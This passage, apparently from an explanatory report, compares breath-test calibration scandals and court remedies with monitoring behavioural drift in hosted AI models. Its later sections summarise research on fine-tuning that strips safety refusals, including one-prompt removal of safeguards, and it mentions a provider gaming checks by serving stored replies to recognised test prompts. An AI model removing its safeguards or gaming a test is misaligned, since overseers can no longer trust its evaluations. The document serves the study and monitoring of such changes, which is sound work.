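The faults also took a long time to find. One began on 5 August, according to the company's status page, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). More than five weeks later, on 12 September, Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that engineers had found the root causes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, internal checks had missed the problems, and it took numerous user reports to identify them. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous monitoring.

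Users complained again the following spring about what looked to them like the same problem, but this time the causes were mostly deliberate updates with unwanted effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to a new default for how much the model reasons, a change to how the company stored earlier reasoning for reuse, and a revised instruction meant to make answers shorter. The updates affected Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and two related products, while customers who sent requests directly to the models saw no change.

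### Measuring change in hosted models

Companies that build on a hosted model, one that runs on the provider's servers, have tried to measure such changes from outside, and so have researchers. The best-known early attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4 because the June version had stopped writing out its steps, and it called almost every number composite. Half of the test numbers were composite, so always answering "composite" would have scored 50 percent. A test using only composite numbers would have made the same change look like an improvement.

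Chen and his colleagues called this drift, but they were comparing two versions that OpenAI had released under separate dates. By the definition used here it was an update, and a customer could have found out about it. A change is harder to detect when the model's name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports tests of how chatbots respond over long conversations to a simulated user with delusional ideas. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as encouraging the delusion, as helpful behaviour. In October, under the same model name, the balance had reversed by a similar factor. A different team had run the August tests, so a difference in method could have contributed, but ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same in both sets of tests, which makes that explanation less likely. OpenAI may well have updated the model deliberately, and for the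 better, but an assessor still relying on the August results in October would have been badly wrong about how it behaved.

Requesting a fixed, dated version removes most of this uncertainty, but perhaps not all. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave the August 2024 version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months, 6,930 queries in all. They found no long-term trend, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20 percent of the variance in scores and moved the average by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that providers may switch to less demanding computation when servers are busy, but they did not test this, and results from one problem on one model may not generalize.

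Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months, using the token-probability method described earlier. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. When they asked some of the providers for an explanation, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. None of the 37 was at OpenAI, and they recorded no change over the same months in the GPT-4o version that Tschisgale and Wulff tested. This is compatible with Tschisgale and Wulff's result, because Chauvin and colleagues compared each 24-hour period with the next, which averages out a daily rhythm, and raised an alarm only for very large shifts.

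Only about 23 percent of the accessible services on one large marketplace reported the probabilities that the method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the text of the answers. It looks for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied, because a tiny change in the system can change which one is more likely. Repeating those prompts and counting the answers costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods, and the researchers ran it on 131 services.

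These cheap methods detect that something has changed, but they don't measure whether the system has become worse. Measuring that requires questions with right and wrong answers. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on about a hundred everyday tasks once a day, for less than $50 a run. Over two weeks in August 2026, scores moved enough from day to day to reorder the rankings, with no steady trend for any model. In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly two days before OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. The timing is suggestive, but a slight dip is hard to interpret when scores fluctuate daily.

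### Monitoring with a fixed test set

The nearest AI equivalent of the control test is a fixed set of prompts. At approval, the certifier runs them through the system and records how often it behaves as required. The certifier then repeats them at intervals, with the same settings, and compares the results with the original ones. There is no outside reference like the 0.10 percent solution, so the approved system's own results have to be the baseline.

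The first task is to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses a method from laboratory practice. He asked each model every question twice and compared the two sets of answers, which should differ only by chance. On one group of 180 prompts, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. A monitor that treated a 3-point fall on those prompts as drift would often raise false alarms.

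The next task is to decide how many prompts to use. Suppose that a model refused 98 percent of dangerous requests when it was approved, and the certifier wants to know if the rate falls to 96 percent. The usual convention accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and asks for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall. Under it, the difference has to be 2.8 times its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. (The figure 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5 percent, and 0.84, for the 80 percent.) With *n* prompts for each version:

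standard error = √[(0.98 × 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.04) / *n*] = √(0.058 / *n*)

Setting 2.8 times this equal to 0.02 gives *n* = 0.058 × (2.8 / 0.02)², or about 1,140 prompts per version.

A fall from 98 to 96 percent in safe answers doubles the number of dangerous ones. With 1,140 prompts, the expected number of dangerous answers rises from about 23 to about 46, which is hard to explain by chance. With 100 prompts, it rises from 2 to 4, which is easy to explain by chance. A 100-prompt test would reliably detect only a fall to about 88 percent, while detecting a fall to 97 percent would take about 3,800 prompts. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could detect only shifts of 11 to 23 points.

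The prompts also have to differ from one another. Six rewordings of one question do not count as six prompts, because a model that fails on one will probably fail on the others. Using the same set of prompts for both versions and comparing the answers pair by pair usually reduces the number of prompts needed.

Repeating the test weekly on an unchanged system, with a 5 percent false alarm rate, would produce two or three false alarms a year. Tightening the rate to 0.1 percent nearly eliminates them but raises the number of prompts needed to about 2,500. Faults that affect few requests are even harder to detect. If one request in a hundred goes to a faulty server, and the refusal rate there drops from 98 to 48 percent, the overall rate falls by only half a point. Detecting that would take nearly 14,000 prompts, which helps explain how a company's internal checks could miss an intermittent fault.

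A monitor that compares each week's results with the previous week's can miss a slow decline, because no single change is large enough to raise an alarm. Comparing every result with the one recorded at approval avoids this.

Even a large test can miss a change if it uses the wrong settings. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. He calls the result drift, although fine-tuning is a deliberate change. He measured how often the model turned down chances to expand its own resources or access. When the model reasoned before answering, it scored within about a point of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it scored 30 points lower. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a certifier who tested only the default setting could approve a model that behaves much worse in use.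 Kaplan tested two small models, and larger ones may differ, but running the test set both ways is an easy precaution.

As with the identity tests, a provider could cheat, here by answering recognised prompts with stored replies from the approved system. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky because the stored replies would not match the service's behaviour elsewhere. Keeping the prompts secret and regularly replacing some of them would make cheating harder, although each new prompt needs its own baseline from the approved system.

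A fixed test set cannot detect drift in the inputs, because its inputs never change. To detect input drift, the operator has to sample real requests and have people or another model judge the answers. If the refusal rate on real requests falls, the system may have changed, or users may have found better ways to ask. Running the fixed set at the same time helps to show which happened. If the rate falls on real requests but holds steady on the fixed prompts, the requests have probably changed. If both rates fall, the system is more likely to have changed.

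## When recalibration fails, and what happens to past results

Repeated tests detect drift only if someone does them properly and reports failures as well as passes. Breath-testing programmes in New Jersey, Massachusetts and Minnesota each fell short of this. Officials then had to decide what to do about readings that courts had already relied on, in some cases years earlier.

### New Jersey: the missing thermometer

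To calibrate New Jersey's Alcotest, the coordinator heats an alcohol solution to 34 degrees Celsius, the generally accepted temperature of human breath. The temperature matters because a warmer solution gives off more alcohol, about 6.5 percent more for each degree. If the solution is colder than the coordinator believes, the vapour is weaker than the label implies. The coordinator then adjusts the instrument to report the labelled value, and from then on it reads too high.

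To guard against this, the state's protocol required the coordinator to confirm with a separate thermometer that each solution was within 0.2 degrees of 34. The thermometer's readings were traceable to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that maintains units of measurement, meaning that a chain of comparisons linked them to the national standard and their uncertainty was known.

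In 2016 prosecutors obtained an indictment against Marc Dennis, who calibrated instruments in five counties. They alleged that he had skipped the thermometer step and falsely certified that he had followed the procedure. Police had taken breath samples from 20,667 people on machines he calibrated, according to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *New Jersey v. Cassidy* (2018). One of them, Eileen Cassidy, had pleaded guilty to drunk driving solely because of her reading and asked to withdraw her plea.

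The court had to decide how much the missing thermometer check mattered when other checks remained, and the state had a reasonable case. Two other probes measured the solution's temperature during calibration. Thomas Brettell, the scientist who designed the protocol, testified that those probes were enough, and no other state using the Alcotest required a NIST-traceable thermometer. The state also argued that ten things would have to go wrong at once before a result became uncertain.

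Joseph Lisa, the retired judge whom the court appointed as special master, was not persuaded that the thermometer was redundant. Draeger made and calibrated both of the other probes, so the thermometer was the only temperature check independent of the manufacturer. The protocol also required a coordinator to abort the calibration if the thermometer gave a reading out of range, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of redundancy. Lisa also found that three fairly minor errors, not ten, could produce an unnoticed miscalibration. Brettell himself had included the thermometer because he feared a bias in the laboratory.

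The control test gives the state's argument some support. An instrument calibrated on a solution one degree too cold would read about 7 percent high, showing 0.107 on a correct 0.10 sample. That is outside the permitted range, so the test would stop. But an instrument calibrated on a solution 0.7 degrees too cold would show about 0.1047 and pass, and it would read a driver's true 0.077 as 0.0806. Undetected errors would therefore tend to be small, at least if the control sample was at the right temperature.

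The justices adopted Lisa's findings and held that results from machines calibrated without the thermometer were inadmissible. They did not need to find any particular reading wrong, because in New Jersey the prosecution must show that a scientific technique is reliable. Doubt about reliability therefore counted against the prosecution, whereas in the English cases on firmware versions it had counted against the driver.

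The court vacated Cassidy's conviction, although she had died by then, and ordered the state to notify everyone affected. It also relaxed the five-year limit on reopening a case because the state had taken about a year to tell people about the problem. It recommended that coordinators write down the thermometer readings in future. Without a record of the temperatures, nobody could tell which of Dennis's calibrations had been sound, so all 20,667 samples were equally in doubt.

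### Massachusetts: the failed worksheets

In Massachusetts, staff did the checks but withheld some of the failed results from defendants. The state police Office of Alcohol Testing had to certify every breath-testing instrument annually. Until September 2014 it had no written procedure for this, and its scientists ticked off steps on worksheets. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), a scientist whose instrument failed would set it aside, file the half-completed worksheet and test it again after a period of rest. The instrument went back to the manufacturer only if it failed again.

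A defence expert would most want to see these "failed worksheets", because an instrument that fails on Monday and passes on Wednesday, with no repair in between, may have an intermittent fault. The worksheets do not prove that any driver received a wrong reading, since the office may have caught the fault in time.

The office's process for answering requests made the worksheets hard to find. Prosecutors asked for records on a form with four boxes, none of them for failed attempts, and the office demanded a court order for anything else. A separate unit of the crime laboratory handled requests for firearms and DNA records, but the alcohol office answered its own and did not usually consult the laboratory's lawyers.

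About 600 defendants challenged the instrument, the Alcotest 9510, in the consolidated case *Ananias*. In February 2017 the trial judge, Robert Brennan, accepted the instrument but not the certifications the office had done before it had a written procedure. The defence learned only after that ruling that the office had withheld failed worksheets. Brennan then kept the results out of court until the office reformed, which is why the excluded period runs so far past 2014.

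Lindsay Hallinan was not part of that group. She had been stopped at a checkpoint in October 2013 and had a reading of 0.23 percent. Her lawyer told her the case was unwinnable, and the next month she admitted to facts sufficient for a guilty finding. When she later tried to withdraw the admission, Brennan refused because she could not connect the office's misconduct to her own test.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reversed the judge's decision and extended the remedy to about 27,000 defendants. Anyone convicted with the help of an Alcotest 9510 result from 1 June 2011 to 18 April 2019 now benefits from a conclusive presumption of egregious government misconduct, which prosecutors cannot rebut. Prosecutors also cannot use the result at a new trial. Defendants who pleaded guilty must still show that the result mattered to their plea, and the state sent notices to more than 27,000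 people to give them the chance to do so.

The remedy covers even drivers who were certainly drunk, as Hallinan's own case shows. Her breath test read 0.23, and no plausible calibration error would produce that reading from a true level below 0.08. A trooper had also described her eyes as red and glassy and her speech as slurred, and she had failed the roadside sobriety tests. The court was concerned with the process, because defendants, drunk or not, could not get a fair hearing on the instrument's reliability while the office was hiding the evidence. Prosecutors can still retry such drivers on the officers' observations.

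### Minnesota: the wrong cylinder data

The Minnesota errors came to light because Charles Ramsay, a defence lawyer, checked a maintenance log against a video. The log, which he was reviewing for a client in Aitkin County, appeared to be in order. An officer had recorded changing the gas cylinder just before the client's test, but his body camera showed that he had not, as Ramsay explained in MPR News' *Attorney who flagged faulty breathalyzers* (2025). The instrument had been checking itself against a different cylinder from the one on record, and 73 cases depended on that record.

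Winona County made a different kind of mistake. *Faulty breath test may have compromised DWI charges* (The Minnesota Star Tribune, 2025) reported that an officer had fitted the instrument with a cylinder meant for portable roadside testers, which was in use from mid-June to mid-September 2025. Winona used the wrong reference, whereas in Aitkin the gas may have been good and the error was in the paperwork.

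According to the Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension's *BCA orders immediate statewide inspection of DWI testing instruments* (2025), the state suspended every instrument on 10 October until local police had checked that the cylinder matched its entry, a check that took about five minutes. As more agencies looked, the number of cases rose from about 275 in five counties to 455 by 6 November, including 170 in Olmsted County and 108 in Blue Earth County. Ramsay believed the true number was much higher, since he had found an error dating from 2020 and police run some 20,000 tests a year. He also said reports indicated that the bureau had known of the problem since 2023, but the bureau says it learned of it in September 2025.

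According to Ramsay, the laboratory first told him that its scientists could not testify to the accuracy of the 73 Aitkin tests. Three weeks after the suspension, the bureau announced that it had recalculated every affected control test using the correct concentration for the installed cylinder, and that all had passed. It said its scientists would now testify that the drivers' results were accurate (Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, *BCA verifies results of DWI tests in question, finds they are accurate*, 2025).

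The logic is sound as far as it goes. A control test passes if the instrument's reading is close enough to the value on file. Suppose the file gives 0.080, the cylinder really holds 0.078, and the test allows a difference of up to 0.004. A reading of 0.079 passes against either value, so the wrong entry does no harm. A reading of 0.083 passes against the false value but fails against the true one, and drivers tested on that instrument would have a valid complaint. The bureau found no cases like the second.

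In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *BCA stands behind disputed DWI tests as 'accurate and reliable'* (2025), Ramsay objected that nobody could check this because the bureau had produced no data to review. The complaint is fair and easy to meet, because a table of the control readings with the recorded and true values would let any expert repeat the arithmetic. That table would not be enough for the Winona tests, where the calculation works only if the maker certified the portable cylinder's concentration closely enough for evidential use. The bureau's announcement discussed only wrongly entered values.

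The recalculation also came after the counties had begun to act. Winona had promised to dismiss its pending cases and invited anyone who had pleaded guilty in the affected months to have the conviction overturned. Aitkin dismissed at least one case and wrote to everyone tested over a one-year period. About a dozen of its cases were still open, and in thirty-odd others the driver had already entered a plea or been sentenced. According to Ramsay, prosecutors will not revive the dismissed cases, so drivers affected by similar errors fared differently depending on the county and the month. Dismissal did not restore a driver's licence, and Ramsay warned that drivers had to challenge the revocation separately.

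Meanwhile, the courts were considering how much of the testing procedure the state must prove. Derek Knapp argued that a deputy had not watched him properly before his test. In May 2025 the Minnesota Court of Appeals (2025) held that the state can get a result admitted by showing that a certified operator ran the test and that the instrument's diagnostic checks found it in working order. The records in the cylinder cases would presumably have met that standard too. Knapp appealed, and the Minnesota Supreme Court's *En Banc Calendar* (2026) listed his case for argument in January, on which side must prove that the observation was proper. Keller (2026) reports in *Minnesota Supreme Court clarifies rules on breathalyzer test results* that a decision by the same court on 12 November will change how judges decide whether breath tests can be used, so the appeals court's standard may not survive.

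### Wrong readings, wrong records and concealment

Separating wrong readings, wrong records and concealment makes these episodes easier to compare. A reading is wrong if it differs from the driver's true alcohol level by more than the instrument's permitted error. A record is wrong if the documents supporting a reading are false, even if the reading is correct. Concealment means withholding evidence from people entitled to see it. Dennis allegedly falsified a record, the Minnesota officers made mistakes in their records, and the Massachusetts office concealed its failures. None of the remedies required proof that a particular driver's reading was wrong.

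| Remedy | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude every result from a period or a set of instruments (New Jersey, Massachusetts) | Reliable dates and a list of the tests | Discards many accurate readings |
| Presume misconduct in every defendant's favour (Massachusetts) | A finding about the office as a whole | Reopens cases in which the driver was plainly over the limit |
| Recalculate with the correct reference value (Minnesota) | Stored readings and the true value | Depends on the honesty and competence of whoever does the arithmetic |

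Recalculation is the most attractive remedy when it is possible, because it can separate good results from bad ones. *Chun* had used a version of it for pending cases, with worksheets for judges, because the printouts still had the original readings. It was not possible for Dennis's calibrations because nobody had the temperatures.

Recalculation is also a poor remedy for concealment. If the Massachusetts office had recalculated its own results, defendants would have had to trust the people who had hidden the worksheets. The presumption also removed the need to prove the same misconduct thousands of times. Hallinan's first motion failed because she had to link the misconduct to her own test, and the office held the records she would have needed.

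The main argument against broad exclusion is that it lets some dangerous drivers off. Aitkin's sheriff made this point when he resisted dismissing the county's cases outright. The argument has some weight, but prosecutors usually bring a second charge of impaired driving that does not depend on the reading. Debbie Lang, a defence lawyer quoted by The Minnesota Star Tribune, thought that charge would be hard to prove unless the driving had been extremely bad. The convictions lost through exclusion would therefore mostly be in cases where a driver was over the limit but showed few outward signs of it.

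### What a review of past AI decisions would need

Suppose a government agency uses an AI model to screen benefit claims, and discovers in June that a faulty update has been making the model too strict since some time in March. The agency needs to find the affected claimants and decide their claims again. To do that, it first needs a record of which version made each decision.

The record would have to identify the same components as a certificate, as they were at that moment, and sometimes the server as well. In 2025, some of Anthropic's Claude requests went to the wrong servers. Customers were still using the model they had asked for, so only a log of where each request went could have identified the affected answers. Aitkin's false entry is a good reason for the software to generate this record itself. A program can calculate a hash of the files it has loaded, whereas a version number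 typed in by an engineer can be wrong in the same way as the officer's cylinder entry.

With that record, the agency could exclude the results from the period when the faulty version was in use and review every claim that version refused. To recalculate the results, the agency would also need to have kept each claimant's original input, and someone would have to be able to run the correct version. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models, but an outside reviewer would still need the company's help to use them.

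A rerun would also be less definite than Minnesota's arithmetic, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The agency could run each refused claim through the correct version twenty times. If that version refused the claim nineteen times, the fault probably made no difference. If it refused the claim eight times, the original decision was little better than chance, and a person should decide the claim.

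Concealment is harder to guard against, since the company that caused a fault usually holds the logs. As a partial safeguard, the company could send an outside body a hash of each day's log, which would reveal any later deletion or alteration. This would have revealed that someone had removed a worksheet from a folder, but not that a worksheet had never been filed.

Under the European Union's AI Act, systems classed as high-risk, such as those that assess benefit claims or job applicants, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, which are changes large enough to require a new assessment, and support monitoring after sale. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that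 produced a match and the people who verified the match. Under an amendment in force since July 2026, the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The Act does not expressly require a log to name the version that made each decision, although a provider could hardly trace a substantial modification without it. A bigger weakness is that developers and the organisations using their systems need only keep logs for six months, unless other law requires longer. Massachusetts had to look back almost eight years, and Ramsay found a Minnesota error that was five years old. Developers must keep technical documentation, including the system's versions and the changes made to it, for ten years. A reviewer in the fourth year might therefore learn when a faulty version was in service but not which people it had been used to assess.

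The evidence may also be split between the system's developer, which knows when the version changed, and the agency using it, which knows the claimants' names. New Jersey could notify the 20,667 drivers in the Dennis case because the state ran both the calibrations and the prosecutions. An agency that buys its AI from a private company would need a contract requiring the company to report faults, with their dates, before the agency deletes its logs.

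The closest documented precedent is Michigan's review of MiDAS, a system its Unemployment Insurance Agency used to detect fraudulent claims. MiDAS applied human-written rules rather than a trained model, so it counts as AI only in a loose sense. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used it to accuse thousands of people of fraud without staff reviewing their cases. The agency later re-examined 22,427 of these decisions and found no fraud in 93 percent of them.

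Michigan did not need to rerun the software, because staff could judge the evidence in each claimant's file themselves. This kind of review is probably the best remedy for a decision about one person, since it does not depend on any version of the system being right. But it is slow, and it works only if the file contains the evidence and not just the system's conclusion. Many claimants got their corrections after the state had seized their wages or tax refunds.

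## Updates that change behaviour after approval

Deliberate updates can cause problems even when checks are careful and records are open. In two of the breath-test disputes, an update changed the rule for deciding whether a driver's test was valid. The instruments measured alcohol as accurately as before, so accuracy tests did not detect the change.

### From version 3.8 to version 3.11

The Alcotest pilot in Pennsauken ran from December 2000 to December 2001 with firmware version 3.8. In *State v. Foley* (2003), Judge Orlando accepted the instrument but objected that too many people failed to complete the test. Police had charged 99 of about 357 people with refusal. Richard Saferstein, the defence expert, set aside 38 who had not blown at all and found that 36 of the others had blown at least a litre of air. One driver's three attempts, of 1.0, 1.5 and 1.6 litres, failed for three different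 reasons: too little air, too short a breath, and a reading that had not levelled off. Orlando barred refusal charges against anyone who had blown at least half a litre until the state had fixed the problem and shown in the field that the fix worked.

The ruling also dealt with tolerance, the allowed gap between a driver's readings. For its old breathalyzers, New Jersey had required two readings within 0.01 percent of each other. Brettell, the state scientist who designed the Alcotest protocol, had set version 3.8 to allow 0.01 percent or 10 percent, whichever was greater, between the highest and lowest of the four readings. Judge Orlando wrote that the allowance was 0.01 percent or plus or minus 10 percent of an average. That range is 20 percent wide, so the judge approved twice the percentage that the instrument used.

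According to the New Jersey Supreme Court, the state told Draeger to reprogram the Alcotest to accept a wider range of readings, although Brettell knew that this was a mistake. Brettell wanted to bring New Jersey into line with other states and to answer criticism that the instrument demanded too many third breaths. Version 3.11 accepted a test if all four readings were within 0.01 percent or 10 percent of their mean, whichever was greater. King (2007) calculated in *Findings and Conclusions of Remand Court* that a driver with a mean of 0.20 could now have readings 0.04 apart, compared with 0.02 under version 3.8 and 0.01 under the breathalyzer rule.

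There were reasonable arguments for a wider range. Washington State used plus or minus 10 percent, and the National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, recommended a limit of 0.02. Brettell also pointed out that the Alcotest reported only the lowest of four readings, which made up for some of the extra spread. But Rod Gullberg, another of the state's witnesses, thought the New Jersey and Washington ranges were both too generous. He preferred plus or minus 5 percent because it is more likely to expose an error, and by the end of the hearings Brettell also favoured a tighter rule. The state had adopted the wider range based on a sentence that its own scientist knew to be wrong.

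Drivers had little chance of learning about firmware changes. The *Foley* defendants had asked for public notice of these changes and for the version number on every printed result. Orlando required neither, reasoning that the requests went beyond a hearing on reliability and that a firmware change would not affect how the public behaves.

The state's own checks did not stop the software from changing either. According to King, Draeger's next version, 3.9, never reached New Jersey. In June 2004 the company supplied a trial copy of 3.10. Brettell's laboratory tested it on four instruments from July to September, while Draeger was still altering it at his request. Sergeant Kevin Flanagan of the State Police then noticed during training classes that operators could not review four items of data, including the driver's licence number. Draeger fixed this and numbered the result 3.11. Brettell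 did not repeat the validation because he considered these last changes administrative, which seems reasonable for data such as a licence number.

The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tested 3.11 and found it accurate and precise. Such tests compare an instrument's readings with samples of known concentration, so the difference the instrument allows between a driver's two breath readings does not affect the results.

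Middlesex County began using version 3.11 in January 2005. King examined data on 1,865 people, only one of whom had to give a third breath. Gullberg found that about 5 percent of the 1,334 people who had given two acceptable breaths fell outside the range he preferred, so his rule would have required about 67 of them to give another breath.

### One set of readings under three rules

The New Jersey Supreme Court illustrated its new rule with an example that also shows what each version would have done. A driver's first breath reads 0.089 by infrared and 0.080 by fuel cell, and the second reads 0.091 and 0.084. The highest and lowest readings are 0.011 apart, and the mean of all four is 0.086. Ten percent of the mean is less than 0.01, so the fixed figure applies under each rule.

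| Rule | What it allows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3.8 | Highest and lowest no more than 0.010 apart | The gap is 0.011, so the driver must blow again |
| Version 3.11 | Every reading within 0.010 of the mean, so 0.076 to 0.096 | Accepted, with a reported result of 0.08 |
| The court's 2008 rule | Every reading within 0.005 of the mean, so 0.081 to 0.091 | The 0.080 reading is outside the range, so the test is invalid |

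Version 3.11 would have put this driver at the legal limit, which is enough to convict. Under version 3.8, the driver would have given a third breath sample, and a lower result might have brought the reported figure down to 0.07. The court said the wider tolerance had deprived some drivers of "a third, and perhaps dispositive, test".

A third breath can also hurt a driver. Suppose the first breath reads 0.092 and 0.091 and the second reads 0.079 and 0.078. Version 3.11 accepts all four readings because they are close enough to their mean of 0.085, and it reports 0.07. The other two rules require a third breath, which could produce a result of 0.09 if it is close to the first. The wider tolerance helped some drivers and harmed others, which gives some support to the state's claim that it had not affected anyone's rights.

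The court's other argument is harder to answer. The tolerance exists to catch tests that have gone wrong, for example because of alcohol left in the mouth or a faulty sensor. A large gap between readings raises doubts about the instrument, especially when the readings are low. A rule that requires another breath from only one person in 1,865 can catch very few such faults.

King recommended a tighter range for the future but would have let past results stand. The justices disagreed and made the state recheck pending cases. The recheck could identify drivers who should have given a third breath sample, but it couldn't establish what that sample would have shown.

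The correction also did not fully restore the behaviour of version 3.8. That version would have accepted three readings of 0.089 and one of 0.080, because the highest and lowest differ by only 0.009. Under the 2008 rule, the mean of 0.08675 sets the lower limit at 0.08175, so the 0.080 reading is too low and the test fails.

### Minnesota's 240 software

In Minnesota an update made valid tests harder to complete. The Intoxilyzer 5000EN accepted a breath if the driver started at 0.17 litres per second or more, kept up at least 0.15 for two seconds and blew at least 1.1 litres, and the alcohol reading had nearly levelled off. Otherwise it reported a "deficient sample". The Minnesota Supreme Court heard that under one version of the firmware, the 240 software, the required volume rose by two thirds, to about 1.8 litres, for people who blew very hard. The figure came from Patrick Pulju, who maintained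 the instruments and trained officers to use them. David Edin, a scientist at the state's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, said that only "exorbitantly" hard blowing caused the problem.

Under Minnesota law, a breath sample is adequate if the instrument analyses it and does not report it as deficient, and a driver who fails to give two adequate samples has refused the test. A driver who blew a hard 1.5 litres, more than the normal requirement, could therefore still face a refusal charge. Instead of treating the rejected sample as a refusal, the officer could explain again how to blow or offer a different test. But a driver told that the first attempt was not good enough may well blow harder on the next one and trigger the same fault.

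Minnesota's rules listed every approved software version, including the faulty one, whereas the English order named a single version that the police might or might not have installed. The Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Instruments for Analyzing Breath Samples* (2004) paired the 240 software with a new version of the instrument's main program. The department's *Instruments for Analyzing Breath Samples* (2006) included another version of the main program, still paired with 240. That same year, breath-testing staff at the Bureau of Criminal Apprehension began exchanging emails with the manufacturer, CMI. They were concerned about whether CMI had changed the conditions for accepting a breath. The approval had identified the software exactly, but evidently had not settled whether those conditions had changed.

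Edin testified that the change affected only which samples the instrument accepted, and Judge Jerome Abrams, who heard the evidence, found the numerical results reliable. Abrams ruled that prosecutors could not use a deficient-sample report from the 240 software unless other evidence showed that the software had not caused it. An officer's observation that the driver had not blown unusually hard was enough. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2012 over three dissents. Law professor Denning concludes in *Breath Tests*, an account of the case, that the state mostly won.

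The ruling is sensible, but it relies on officers having noticed how hard people blew. Officers had little reason to write that down before the fault became known, so a driver whose case depended on it might have to rely on the memory of the officer who had brought the charge.

### Testing the acceptance rule

Both updates changed the acceptance rule, the conditions a test must meet before its result counts. New Jersey loosened the rule, so police could use results that should have prompted another breath. CMI's software tightened it for one group of people, so the instrument rejected good samples. A control test cannot detect either change, because its vapour does not vary as a person's breaths do and is not blown hard into the instrument.

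Officials could have tested the rule directly by applying both tolerances to the readings New Jersey had stored from Pennsauken and counting how many tests changed from rejected to accepted. They could also have checked how often drivers needed a third breath. If about one driver in twenty normally needs one, the chance of seeing none in 100 tests is about 0.6 percent. Middlesex County's records would have shown the change within a few months at most. In Minnesota, asking a few volunteers to blow as hard as they could might have exposed the fault before approval.

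AI models have a rough equivalent. Developers measure a model's skill with standard tests, much as a laboratory measures accuracy with known samples. Whether the model should carry out a request is a separate question, and an update that improves the model's skill can also change which requests it carries out.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

The first well-known evidence came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's paid service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, both trained by their developers to refuse dangerous requests. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions in eleven categories and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

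Training on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the share of harmful answers from 5.5 to about 32 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3 to about 16 percent for Llama. Training on deliberately harmful examples raised it much further, and ten of them, for less than 20 cents, brought GPT-3.5 Turbo close to 90 percent. A company that reviews its customers' training data has some chance of catching harmful examples, but a customer who only wanted a more helpful assistant could get the Alpaca result.

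Reviewing the data more closely might not prevent this. In *What Is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) searched collections of harmless training data for the examples most likely to weaken a model's refusals. After training on 100 of these, a model complied with more than 70 percent of harmful requests, compared with under 20 percent after training on 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or maths questions, and a reviewer looking for dangerous content would have passed them all.

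A likely explanation is that safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that a safety-trained model differs from the version without safety training mainly in the first few word fragments, where it learns to open with a refusal. If the model gets past that opening, it often continues with a harmful answer. Fine-tuning on any task changes the opening words most, so it tends to weaken the refusals.

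They therefore tried a fine-tuning method that limits how far the opening words can change. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on three ordinary tasks, with and without the limit. The figures below are rounded percentages.

| Training task | Task score, before and after ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers, before and after ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers after limited fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
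| Summarising conversations | 26 → 52 | 1.5 → 23 | 3 |
| Writing database queries | 15 → 99 | 1.5 → 15 | 3 |
| School maths problems | 26 → 42 | 1.5 → 3 | 2 |

A developer who looked only at the task scores would have seen three successful updates. The limit preserved nearly all of the gain in summaries and queries, and most of the gain in maths. The damage varied considerably between tasks, so an assessor could not have inferred the result for summaries from the result for maths.

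Safety scores can vary even between repeats of the same training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports surprisingly different scores after changes to the set-up that should not have mattered. The refusal-rate calculations described earlier allow for chance in a model's answers, but training also involves chance. Testing one set of weights therefore gives little information about another set produced by the same recipe. Assessors have to test the weights that will go into service, because approving the training procedure is not enough.

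Two 2026 papers suggest that very little training is needed to remove or restore a model's safeguards. *GRP-Obliteration*, by a Microsoft team, reports that training on a single prompt, a request for a fake news article likely to cause panic, removed the safeguards from 15 models. The team deliberately rewarded compliance, so this is evidence about attackers more than about careless updates. *Safety at One Shot* reports that further training on one safety example could restore the refusals of five fine-tuned models without making them less useful.

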